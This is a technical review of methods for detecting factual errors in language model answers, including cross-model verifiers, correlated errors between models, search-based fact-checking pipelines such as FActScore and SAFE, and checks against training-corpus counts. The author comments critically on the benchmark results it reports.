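*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) combines a verifier with rewordings of the question. It distinguishes errors that depend on the wording of a question from those that depend on the model. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrongly answers in all three samples that 3691 is not prime, though the factors it gives differ. Three rewordings all produce the correct answer, and so does the verifier.

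The method, called SAC3, works as follows:

1. Ask a language model for ten rewordings of the question, and discard any that change its meaning.
2. Put the rewordings to the original model, and put both the original question and the rewordings to the verifier.
3. For each set of replies, compute the share that disagrees with the original answer. A language model compares each question and answer as a pair, since "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another.
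4. Add the shares, giving the verifier's two shares a weight λ:

$$Z = Z_{\text{reworded}} + \lambda\,(Z_{\text{verifier}} + Z_{\text{verifier, reworded}})$$

On a test of only false answers about prime numbers, checking the original model's samples caught 48%, rewording caught 93%, and a 33-billion-parameter verifier called Guanaco caught 94%. On false claims about which US senators attended which colleges, rewording caught 97%, but Guanaco caught only 46% because it often declined to answer. Both tests used prewritten false answers, so they don't measure how well the method catches errors the model generates itself.

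The other two tests used answers that GPT-3.5 had generated and people had checked. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the AUROC was 0.74 for the sampling check, 0.81 for rewording and 0.88 for Guanaco. On Natural Questions, Guanaco scored 0.73, below rewording at 0.77, and combining the two also gave 0.77. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that a larger λ helped on HotpotQA, where the verifier was better than GPT-3.5 at the task, and a smaller one helped on Natural Questions.

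### Choosing when to consult the verifier

Running a large verifier on every question takes a lot of compute, so Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, propose using it on only some questions. They draw ten answers from the original model and compute the average disagreement between them. If the disagreement is very low, they accept the answer, and if it is very high, they flag it. If it falls in between, they draw ten answers from the verifier and check whether the two models agree.

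They also tested whether a better agreement score could replace the verifier. They trained a neural network on all the pairwise comparisons between the ten answers to estimate the best result any method could achieve from those comparisons alone. Existing scores already came close to that estimate. Adding a verifier raised the best achievable result, even when the verifier was weaker than the original model.

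This reduced verifier calls only modestly. With Llama-3-70B as verifier, keeping 95% of the improvement in AUROC required calling it on 72% to 86.5% of questions, depending on the dataset. More seriously, self-consistent errors fall in the range that the verifier does not check.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, criticise the rule for this reason. They pooled answers from ten tasks and looked at the 5% on which the original model was most consistent. Among these, disagreement with other models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. On answers where the original model was less consistent, disagreement with other models was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

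Their score starts with the average dissimilarity between a model's own answers, which is 1 − *S*<sub>self</sub> if *S*<sub>self</sub> is their average similarity. They then add the extent to which the model resembles itself more than it resembles other models:

$$(1 - S_{\text{self}}) + (S_{\text{self}} - S_{\text{cross}}) = 1 - S_{\text{cross}}$$

The model's similarity to itself cancels out, so the total is its average disagreement with the other models. A model that repeats one wrong answer scores zero on the first term, but if its average similarity to the others is 0.2, its total is 0.8.

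For a fair comparison, Hamidieh and colleagues drew ten answers in each condition, either ten from one model or two from each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cross-model score was better on average on every task, with an AUROC gain of 0.15 on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The gain was small on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several valid answers, but models may also disagree less there because they have learned the same misconceptions.

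### Errors that models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

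Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture had more correlated errors. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and architectures. When they used one model's answers to grade another's, they overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because this method marked shared errors as correct.

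Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found the same pattern for answers that models repeat across samples, comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA-Diamond questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases for Haiku 4.5, 10 of 14 for Sonnet 4.6 and 6 of 12 for Opus 4.7. The rate expected by chance, given how often each model picks each letter, was 27% to 38%, and the difference from chance was not statistically significant for Opus. GPT-4.1 repeated these shared wrong answers in about 85% of its samples on average, and the Claude models in about 78%.

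These rates are close to the 65% to 77% that Althoubi found for two wrong samples from one 8B model. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, and Ding compared each model's most common answer rather than single samples. Some of the shared errors may also be faults in the test. Ding notes that a few questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled. All four models missed six of the 46, including one where they all chose D and the answer key lists B.

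In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 0.843, below the best single model at 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this doesn't show that the group usually had the knowledge to answer, because fifteen random guesses on a four-option question would include the correct answer 98.7% of the time.

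These figures seem to contradict the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found, but they measure different things. The leaderboard figures count only questions that both models got wrong. The 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, including those that Llama-3.1-70B got right. For a verifier that answers the question itself, the share of errors that escape is a product:

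$$P(\text{same error} \mid A \text{ wrong}) = P(B \text{ wrong} \mid A \text{ wrong}) \times P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

Let *A* be the original model and *B* the verifier. Suppose *B* also misses 32% of the questions *A* gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as *A* on 60% of those. *B* then repeats 19.2% of *A*'s errors. If *B* gives the shared wrong answer in every sample for only half of these questions, the overlap by Tan and colleagues' definition is 9.6%, even though the models agree on 60% of the questions they both miss.

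The 9.6% figure probably understates the errors that a simple comparison of answers would miss. As this example shows, a verifier that answers only once can match the original error even if it would not give that answer consistently. The verifier also had five times as many parameters as the model it checked, and a smaller one would probably get more of the questions wrong.

Two models are more likely to match by accident on multiple-choice questions, which offer only a few wrong answers, than on open questions, which allow many more. Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions also comes from shared position biases. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 and its smaller version chose D only about 15% of the time, whichever answer was there. Even on open questions, a widespread misconception can still lead two models to the same wrong answer.

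A more accurate verifier gets fewer questions wrong, but its remaining errors are more likely to match the original model's. If a weak verifier is also wrong on 40% of the questions the original model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in half of those cases, 20% of the original model's errors go undetected. If a stronger verifier is wrong on 20% of those questions and gives the same wrong answer in 70% of those cases, 14% go undetected. The stronger verifier still catches more errors in this example, but its agreement on a hard question is weaker evidence than its overall accuracy suggests.

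### Errors passed between models

In many systems, several models exchange messages before settling on one answer, so an error can spread from one model to another. Their agreement may look like independent confirmation when they are all repeating the same claim.

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, modelled the spread of hallucinations between language models as contagion. Six different models answered 1,317 questions from TruthfulQA and TriviaQA over five rounds, reading their neighbours' previous answers each time. In the mathematical model, a claim, even a false one, is more likely to spread when its source is confident, when the source and the receiving model already agree on most things, and when the source is influential in the network.

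Jamshidi measured how false claims spread between models using the reproduction number from epidemiology, where a value above 1 means an infection keeps spreading. The number was 1.08 overall and 1.21 in networks where a few models had most of the connections. Jamshidi also tested a defence that checked claims against outside evidence, gave unreliable models less weight and sometimes isolated them. With the defence, the overall number fell to 0.81 and the share of false claims fell from 11.8% to 7.2%. Because the defence used outside evidence, the result doesn't show how much the models could have corrected each other without it.

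A simple precaution is to have the verifier answer before it sees the original answer, as both Xue and colleagues and Hamidieh and colleagues do. This prevents the verifier from picking up an error from the original answer, but it can't remove an error that both models learned in training.

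## Checking claims by search

Two models can share an error because they learned from much of the same text, but searching for documents doesn't depend on any model's memory. If a chemistry handbook lists hydrogen chloride as the gas that escapes from concentrated hydrochloric acid, the entry stays the same no matter how sure a model is that the gas is hydrogen.

Supporters of search argue that only outside evidence can expose an error the model is sure of. Probes and follow-up questions work only if the error leaves some sign, such as an unusual pattern of activations or a different answer when the question is reworded. A model that has learned a wrong fact as firmly as a right one may show neither. But a check against documents is only as good as the documents it retrieves, according to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025).

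Most search-based checkers follow a sequence that began with Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who checked claims against Wikipedia. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) extended it to the open web in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, with a system called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). The steps are now fairly standard:

1. Split the answer into claims that each contain one piece of information.
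2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Write search queries for the claim.
4. Retrieve documents or passages.
5. Have a language model judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
6. Combine the verdicts into a score for the whole answer.

In FActScore, the last step is a simple average. If *A* is the set of claims in an answer *y*, and *C* is the source of knowledge, the score is

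$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

### One false claim at every step

Suppose a model writes in every sample, "Keep concentrated hydrochloric acid in a ventilated cabinet, because it gives off hydrogen gas, which is flammable." The claim that the acid gives off hydrogen gas is false, and each step of the pipeline could miss it.

The splitter should produce three claims: the acid belongs in a ventilated cabinet, the acid gives off hydrogen gas, and hydrogen gas is flammable. If it merges the last two into "hydrogen gas is flammable", the false claim that the acid gives off hydrogen is never checked. Some systems also check only part of a long answer. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) had models write encyclopedia articles from memory and checked up to ten claims from each, although GPT-5-mini's articles averaged 885 words.

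Splitting a text into claims can also hide an error in how true facts are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a biography that mixes up two men called Dick Hanley, one from American football and one from swimming. The biography gets a perfect FActScore because Wikipedia supports each fact for one man or the other.

The second claim now reads "It gives off hydrogen gas", and the rewriting step has to replace "it". If that step produces "Hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen gas" and drops the detail about storage, the claim becomes partly true, because the acid does release hydrogen when it touches zinc or iron.

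Suppose a model wrongly claims that a bottle of hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen gas. A search for "hydrochloric acid hydrogen gas" will find plenty of pages about school experiments with zinc, in which the acid does produce hydrogen. Asking which gas escapes from a bottle of the acid is better because the question doesn't contain the error. *OpenFC* (2026), an agent that checks claims on the open web, is instructed to search for evidence on both sides.

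Some systems skip the search when a model is already confident about a claim. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes one such checker, FaStFact, which uses a model's confidence to settle some claims before searching. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to run the whole pipeline, and it skips the search for a group of related claims when it is highly confident in all of them. Skipping searches saves a lot of computation, but it makes the check depend on a model's confidence again, which search was supposed to avoid. This does the most harm when the checking model has learned the same error as the model it checks.

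EAVer's verdicts were right for 85.1% of high-confidence claims, 67.3% of medium-confidence claims and 80.4% of low-confidence claims. Most claims in the test were true, so a checker could do quite well on the high-confidence claims by approving nearly everything. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims are deceptively familiar and lead to vague queries. For example, a search on the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922.

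Claims about hydrochloric acid are easy to check by search because many references cover it, but other claims are harder. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) used a 9-billion-parameter model to check the same 293 claims against two collections of evidence. When the collection contained only passages that annotators had marked as relevant, one search found all the evidence needed for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Replacing it with all of Wikipedia, or with hundreds of archived web pages per claim, lowered accuracy by 17 to 29 points. Letting the model plan further searches did not recover the loss.

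Poor evidence can be worse than none. In a cross-benchmark test reported in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found that replacing retrieved evidence with the annotators' own raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. On ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media, the Llama 3.1 models they tested were less accurate with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone.

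Once a search finds the right passage, a judge must still decide whether it supports or refutes the claim. If the passage says that the acid gives off "fumes of hydrogen chloride" but doesn't rule out hydrogen, a strict judge may answer "not enough information". Pavlíček and colleagues saw this happen when their judge would not accept that a description of *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction refutes the claim that it is a horror film.

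A judge can also reach the right conclusion but report the wrong verdict. One of their test claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence refuting the claim, and the judge correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. An automatic rule changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage backed it. Eight of the ten judge models they tested produced contradictions of this kind.

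Of the 293 claims, the system wrongly labelled 34 as lacking evidence, although the judge had all the evidence it needed for 33 of them. The judge declined to decide 15 of those 33, and automatic rules overturned its verdicts on the other 18. One rule applied extra scrutiny to claims that report what somebody said. It blocked a correct refutation of a claim about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County because the claim contained the word "declared".

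Even if every earlier step works, averaging the verdicts can hide a false claim. Two of the three claims about hydrochloric acid are true, so the answer scores 67%. A system that rejects only answers below 60% would accept it. An operator has to look at the verdicts on individual claims to catch the error.

### FActScore, SAFE and the accuracy of an average

Min and colleagues first had people check model-written biographies against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the most obscure.

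Human checking cost about $4 per biography, which motivated an automatic version that came within two points of the human scores. Its verdicts on individual claims were much less accurate. For ChatGPT's biographies, the best version differed from the human score by only 0.4 points, but its F1 on unsupported claims was 70.5%. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high.

The gap arises because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Suppose that 42 of 100 claims are false, and a checker misses 12 of them but wrongly flags 12 true ones. It correctly reports that 58% of the claims are true, yet it has caught only 30 of the 42 false ones, or 71%. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge, it did better on individual claims, with an F1 of 80.2%, but its estimate of the average was worse because it mostly erred by approving unsupported claims.

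Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with human raters on about 16,000 claims, and the two agreed on 72%. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. If SAFE was right whenever it agreed with the raters, its accuracy was about 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76, or 93%. This estimate is optimistic, since SAFE and the raters could both be wrong about a claim they agreed on, and the researchers were judging a system they had built. It also covers true and false claims together, so it doesn't give SAFE's recall on the false ones.

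### Recall on false claims

Later systems try to search less and judge claims more accurately. VeriScore skips unverifiable statements, FIRE keeps searching until it can decide whether a claim is true, and VeriFastScore uses one trained model to extract and judge all the claims in an answer.

Zheng and colleagues compared these systems with EAVer on two benchmarks, one from the VeriFastScore project and another, FaStFact-Bench, that has human labels. They report the *false support rate*, the share of unsupported claims that a system labels as supported. With only two possible verdicts, recall on unsupported claims is 100% minus this rate. The table also gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

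| System | Searches per answer | False support, VeriFastScore | False support, FaStFact-Bench | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 0 | 89% | 90% | 54.3 |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 74% | 61% | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 69% | 42% | 72.2 |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 57% | 47% | 64.6 |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 64% | 66% | 62.1 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 55% | 50% | 60.9 |
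| FIRE | 37.7 | 64% | 48% | 69.3 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 38% | 36% | 65.0 |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 42% | 36% | 74.1 |

Even the best systems judge more than a third of unsupported claims to be supported. Search helps weak models most. On FaStFact-Bench, training Qwen3-8B to search and judge claims cut this false support rate from about 90% to 36%. Claude Opus 4.8 had a rate of 42% without search, and a higher macro-F1 than all the older search pipelines.

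I wouldn't rely on the SAFE and FIRE results that Zheng and colleagues report for the VeriFastScore benchmark. The two sets of scores differ by at most 0.01 points on all three measures, which is hard to explain for two different systems.

The false support rate probably makes every system in the table look better than it is. Zheng and colleagues score verdicts only on extracted claims that match a claim in the reference list, so a false claim that a system loses at the splitting step doesn't count against it. They also don't report how many true claims each system flags, so a low false support rate could just mean that a system flags nearly every claim, true or false.

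Accuracy can also be misleading when most claims are false. One of Pavlíček and colleagues' datasets, AVeriTeC, has 100 real-world claims, 66 of which are labeled refuted. With the annotators' evidence, their system was 65% accurate, slightly below the 66% it would have got by answering "refuted" every time. It correctly refuted 42 of the 66 false claims (64%). When it had to find the evidence in archived web pages, it refuted only 20 (30%).

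Many of these tests use human labels to decide which claims are false, but those labels are less reliable than they look for difficult material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own fields, and hid among them test claims with known answers. Four in five of the test claims contained a deliberate error, and the rest were supported. The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly, which means they caught between about half and three quarters of the errors, depending on how many supported claims they got right.

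The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing evidence from AI checkers that disagreed with the existing labels. Huang and colleagues' own checker reads the whole report for context, searches for documents and asks detailed questions about each one. Its accuracy on the resulting benchmark was 27.5 percentage points higher than SAFE's, but this figure covers all claims, not only confident errors.

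None of these evaluations reports recall on self-consistent or high-certainty errors. Zheng and colleagues break down EAVer's accuracy by confidence, but they use the checker's confidence, not that of the model that wrote the answer. The closest evidence is from Kim and colleagues, who found that methods with external knowledge corrected about 20% of persistent errors, but this measures correction rather than detection.

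Researchers could test whether search detects self-consistent errors as well as inconsistent ones by collecting matched sets of both, as Tan and colleagues did, and comparing a search pipeline's recall on each set at the same false-alarm rate. If search works independently of the model's certainty, the two recalls should be similar. They could differ if the errors that models repeat across samples also appear on many web pages.

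### Contradicted claims and claims without evidence

Documents can contradict a false claim or fail to mention it. FActScore labels both cases "not supported". Min and colleagues examined 30 such claims from PerplexityAI and found that 13 were each contradicted by a single Wikipedia sentence. For another seven, the only sign of an error was that a page left out something it would be expected to include if the claim were true, such as a film missing from an actor's page.

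Saeed and Razniewski compared claims in GPT-5-mini's articles with Wikipedia, for subjects that Wikipedia covers, and counted contradicted claims separately from unsettled ones. On average, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and didn't settle the other 30.5%. The articles started from one subject, and each further step followed links from the previous articles, so the subjects became more obscure.

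| Steps from the starting subject | Subjects found in Wikipedia | Supported | Contradicted | No sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The data don't show, as Saeed and Razniewski conclude, that the model doesn't make more false claims about obscure subjects and that the evidence just runs out. Contradicting a claim takes evidence too, so if a model invents more details about an obscure person, most of them will end up in the last column. Min and colleagues took 30 claims about rarely mentioned people that Wikipedia didn't support, searched the whole web, and found support for only three. The other 27 weren't necessarily false, but the result gives little reason to assume that most were true.

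Detection therefore depends heavily on how an operator treats missing evidence. Take 100 claims with the proportions in the last row, and suppose that 20 of the 43 claims without evidence are false. With the one contradicted claim, that makes 21 false claims and 79 true ones. A checker that flags only contradicted claims catches one of the 21 errors, or about 5%, with no false alarms. A checker that also flags claims without evidence catches all 21, but it also flags 23 true claims, a false-alarm rate of 29%. The choice matters much less on well-documented subjects, where only 4% of claims lack evidence.

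Pavlíček and colleagues' results show the same trade-off on real claims. Given the AVeriTeC annotators' evidence, their system labelled 19 of the 66 false claims "not enough information". An operator who flagged every claim that the system did not call supported would catch at least 61 of the 66 instead of 42, but would also flag four of the 21 true claims.

Judges can't always tell when evidence is missing. In the same study, 65 Wikipedia claims had the reference label "not enough information". When the system searched the small collections, which often held nothing on the subject, it labelled 49 correctly. When it searched all of Wikipedia, it labelled only 14 correctly, and nearly all of its mistakes were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". A search of a large collection almost always returns something related, and the judge then tends to choose one of those two verdicts.

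"Contradicted" verdicts need checking too. A human annotator reviewed 99 of the verdicts behind the LLMpedia figures, 33 of each type, and judged only 24 claims to be contradicted. So the true share of contradicted claims may be smaller than 1.2%.

### Comparing search with other detectors

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, compared several families of detector on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They explain errors through *latent keys*, associations that a question activates and that lead the model to an answer. If *x* is the question and *k* a key, the probability of an answer *y* is

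$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, k)$$

One of their questions asks whether the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records and was not associated with the All-Stars is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model chooses Clapton anyway, possibly because it links the record label more strongly with Clapton.

In the equation, such an error comes from the first factor, because the model has the right knowledge but activates the wrong key. Tong and colleagues call this *context distraction*, and it corresponds roughly to a known-answer error. A *wrong-knowledge* error, which is close to a false-belief error, comes from the second factor. The model activates the right key, but the key leads to a false answer. Their other two types are *knowledge deficit*, where the right key leads to no clear answer, and *unstable inference*, where several keys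 compete about equally.

They designed a detector for context distraction:

1. Measure how strongly the model prefers its own answer to an alternative.
2. Neutralise each keyword in the question in turn, and find the ones that change this preference most.
3. Remove an influential keyword and repeat the measurement on the remaining ones.
4. Train a classifier to predict errors from the pattern of changes.

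If "Warner Bros. Records" was misleading the model, then without it the model should rely on the other clue and shift its preference to Stewart. If the original answer was correct, removing the clue behind it usually leaves the model undecided.

This method can't work in the same way for a wrong-knowledge error, since the model has no right answer to recover. Uncertainty methods are weak too, because the model may make the same error each time. Tong and colleagues therefore argue that comparison with outside evidence is the most direct test for these errors. The table shows their AUROCs, and its last row gives the share of errors they classed as wrong knowledge. The first column covers the ScientistQA questions for which a separate test showed that the model had the relevant knowledge.

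| Family | Method | ScientistQA, known facts | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K (mathematics) | DROP (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword removal | Tong and colleagues' method | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
| Activations | Aiersilan-style | 0.730 | 0.646 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.826 |
| Activations | SAPLMA | 0.671 | 0.657 | 0.840 | 0.719 | 0.869 |
| Activations | ICR Probe | 0.573 | 0.569 | 0.726 | 0.707 | 0.837 |
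| Uncertainty | SelfCheckGPT | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| Uncertainty | SeSE | 0.560 | 0.552 | 0.705 | 0.632 | 0.749 |
| Uncertainty | Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |
| Evidence | MiniCheck, unilateral | 0.717 | 0.809 | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.604 |
| Evidence | MiniCheck, contrastive | 0.926 | 0.987 | 0.823 | 0.506 | 0.526 |
| | *Wrong-knowledge share of errors* | 0% | 5.4% | 47.6% | 7.2% | 8.6% |

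The evidence-based method gets the highest score in the table, 0.987 on ScientistQA. But the researchers gave the checker full profiles of the scientists after the model had answered, so it didn't have to search for anything. A real pipeline could lose the evidence at any step before the check. Also, very few of the errors on ScientistQA come from wrong knowledge.

TriviaQA is the better test of their argument, because nearly half of the model's errors on it are wrong-knowledge errors. The best evidence-based method scores 0.823 there, which is higher than all three uncertainty methods, as they would expect, but lower than keyword removal and two of the three activation methods. Tong and colleagues don't report scores on wrong-knowledge errors alone, so their claim about outside evidence depends on the reasoning behind their categories. Those categories are approximate, because they come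 from repeated answers and from separate knowledge tests that differ between benchmarks.

Some of keyword removal's success may also come from the alternative answer in its first step. When the alternative is correct, the detector has information that a user with only the model's answer wouldn't have. For GSM8K and DROP, Tong and colleagues had a language model write the alternative, which is closer to what a deployed system could do.

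## Looking answers up in the training data

A detector can check a claim against the model's training data instead of documents found by a web search. Supporters of this approach argue that a model's factual knowledge comes from that data, so a claim with no trace there is probably made up. Like a web search, this check doesn't depend on how sure the model is.

### Searching trillions of tokens

A training corpus is far too long to scan for every question. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, made lookups fast with a *suffix array*, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the toy string "aabaca", the sorted list is:

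| Rank | Text from this position to the end | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | aabaca | 1 |
| 3 | abaca | 2 |
| 4 | aca | 4 |
| 5 | baca | 3 |
| 6 | ca | 5 |

Entries that begin with the same phrase are next to each other, so counting the phrase only requires finding the first and last of them. For example, the entries that begin with "a" have ranks 1 to 4, so "a" occurs four times. Because the list is in order, each step of the search can rule out half of the remaining entries, and about 41 steps are enough for a list of 1.4 trillion entries.

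The index needs seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its position. For RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index is about 10 terabytes and took two days to build on one machine. The engine then counts a phrase's occurrences in less than 20 milliseconds on average. Liu, Min and colleagues indexed four open corpora with about 5 trillion tokens in total.

The engine can also count how often two phrases occur near each other. *Counting Clues* (2025) used it to count pairs of diagnoses and medical concepts, and describes its limits. The two phrases can be at most 1,000 tokens apart, and the result is only an estimate if either occurs more than 500,000 times. A capital letter or a leading space changes the tokens, so a query has to include each variant.

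### Tracing an answer to its sources

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same engine to show readers which parts of an answer appear word for word in the training data. It works with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data. The largest model's training data contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents.

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear verbatim in the training data. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence.
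2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, which are usually long and contain uncommon words. The system keeps about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how relevant they are to the question and answer.

Looking up an answer of average length takes about 4.5 seconds. In one example, OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The system highlights those words, and the reader can open a matching document and usually find the address of the original web page.

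Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that readers shouldn't treat a match as supporting evidence, or as the cause of the model's answer. The false claim about hydrochloric acid, for example, could match a page about the zinc experiment. A true sentence may have no match if its wording is new. The system helps a reader investigate a claim, but the researchers don't measure how many errors readers find with it.

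### Counts as a warning

Counts of how often a name appears in the training data are easier to turn into an automatic check. Models know less about obscure subjects, and *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023) found that making models larger mainly improves their memory for popular facts. A rare name in a question therefore signals a higher risk of error before the model answers.

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, used counts in OLMo-2's training corpus of about 4 trillion tokens to decide when a model should look something up. Their system has two triggers:

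1. Before the model answers, count how often each name in the question appears in the corpus. The trigger fires if the average is below 1,000.
2. After each sentence, a small extraction model turns the sentence into triples of a subject *h*, a relation *r* and an object *t*. The trigger fires if the subject and object of any triple never appear together within 1,000 tokens.

In symbols, the second trigger fires when

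$$\min_{(h,r,t)} \text{cooc}(h,t) = 0$$

where cooc(*h*, *t*) is the number of times the two appear together. The formula ignores the relation because writers can express it in many ways, such as "worked at" or "employed by", while names vary less.

When a trigger fires, the system retrieves three passages from Wikipedia, and the model answers or rewrites the sentence with them in its prompt. In one example, the model had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The film's name is rare, so the first trigger fired, and the model correctly named the director as Xawery Żuławski. It then gave his mother as "Anna Żuławski". The two names never appear together in the corpus, so the second trigger fired, and the model corrected the answer to Małgorzata Braunek. On the same question, DRAGIN, a rival method that relies on the model's own uncertainty, assigned low uncertainty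 to the wrong director.

Min, Zhang and colleagues tested the system on questions that require combining several facts. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference. "Best alternative" is the highest score among the other methods, including answering without retrieval.

| Model | 2WikiMultihopQA: no retrieval | Best alternative | QuCo-RAG | HotpotQA: no retrieval | Best alternative | QuCo-RAG |
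|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.1 | 25.3 | 32.7 | 22.6 | 29.7 | 35.3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 28.5 | 29.7 | 41.7 | 24.4 | 29.7 | 35.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 33.3 | 37.4 | 46.8 | 22.0 | 30.8 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.5 | 33.5 | 38.4 | 20.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.4 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 21.6 | 38.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5-chat | 50.1 | 51.0 | 59.7 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 48.4 |

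These scores depend on the retrieval as well as the triggers. With OLMo-2-7B on 2WikiMultihopQA, removing the first trigger lowered the score by 2.5 points, and removing the second, which checks pairs of names, lowered it by 5.1. Counts helped most clearly on questions whose names never appeared in the corpus. On these, QuCo-RAG scored 22.8%, while DRAGIN, which relies on the model's own uncertainty, scored 12.2%, no better than the 12.8% from answering without retrieval.

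The comparison with web search is less convincing. On 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-5-chat had a slightly lower exact-match score with its built-in search tool than with no retrieval (48.3% against 50.1%). But its F1 score, which gives credit for partly matching answers, was higher with search (69.8 against 67.0), so the way it phrased its answers may partly explain the lower exact-match score.

### Support in the corpus and truth

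A positive count shows that the corpus mentions two things together, not that a claim about them is true. *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) records an example from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Asked who owns Bell Labs, GPT-J chose Google, but the paper's reference answer is Nokia. In the Pile, GPT-J's training corpus, 5,167 documents mention both Bell Labs and Google, while 1,744 mention both Bell Labs and Nokia. Well-known engineers moving from Bell Labs to Google probably explains part of the difference.

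The second trigger would flag the invented mother but not the claim that Google owns Bell Labs. Comparing the counts of the two possible owners would make things worse, because the wrong one appears three times as often.

Min, Zhang and colleagues tried adding the relation to the check. If two names appear together, the system also searches for the subject, relation and object as one phrase, and flags the sentence if it finds no match. This would probably catch the Google error. But if the usual wording in the corpus is that Nokia "acquired" Bell Labs, searching for a phrase with "owned by" could flag the correct answer too.

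| Wrong claim | Names appear together | Pair check | Pair and relation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xawery Żuławski's mother is Anna Żuławski | Never | Flags | Flags |
| Google owns Bell Labs | Often | Passes | Probably flags |
| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon | Almost certainly often | Passes | Probably passes |

The last claim would probably pass both checks because so many pages repeat it, including pages that debunk it.

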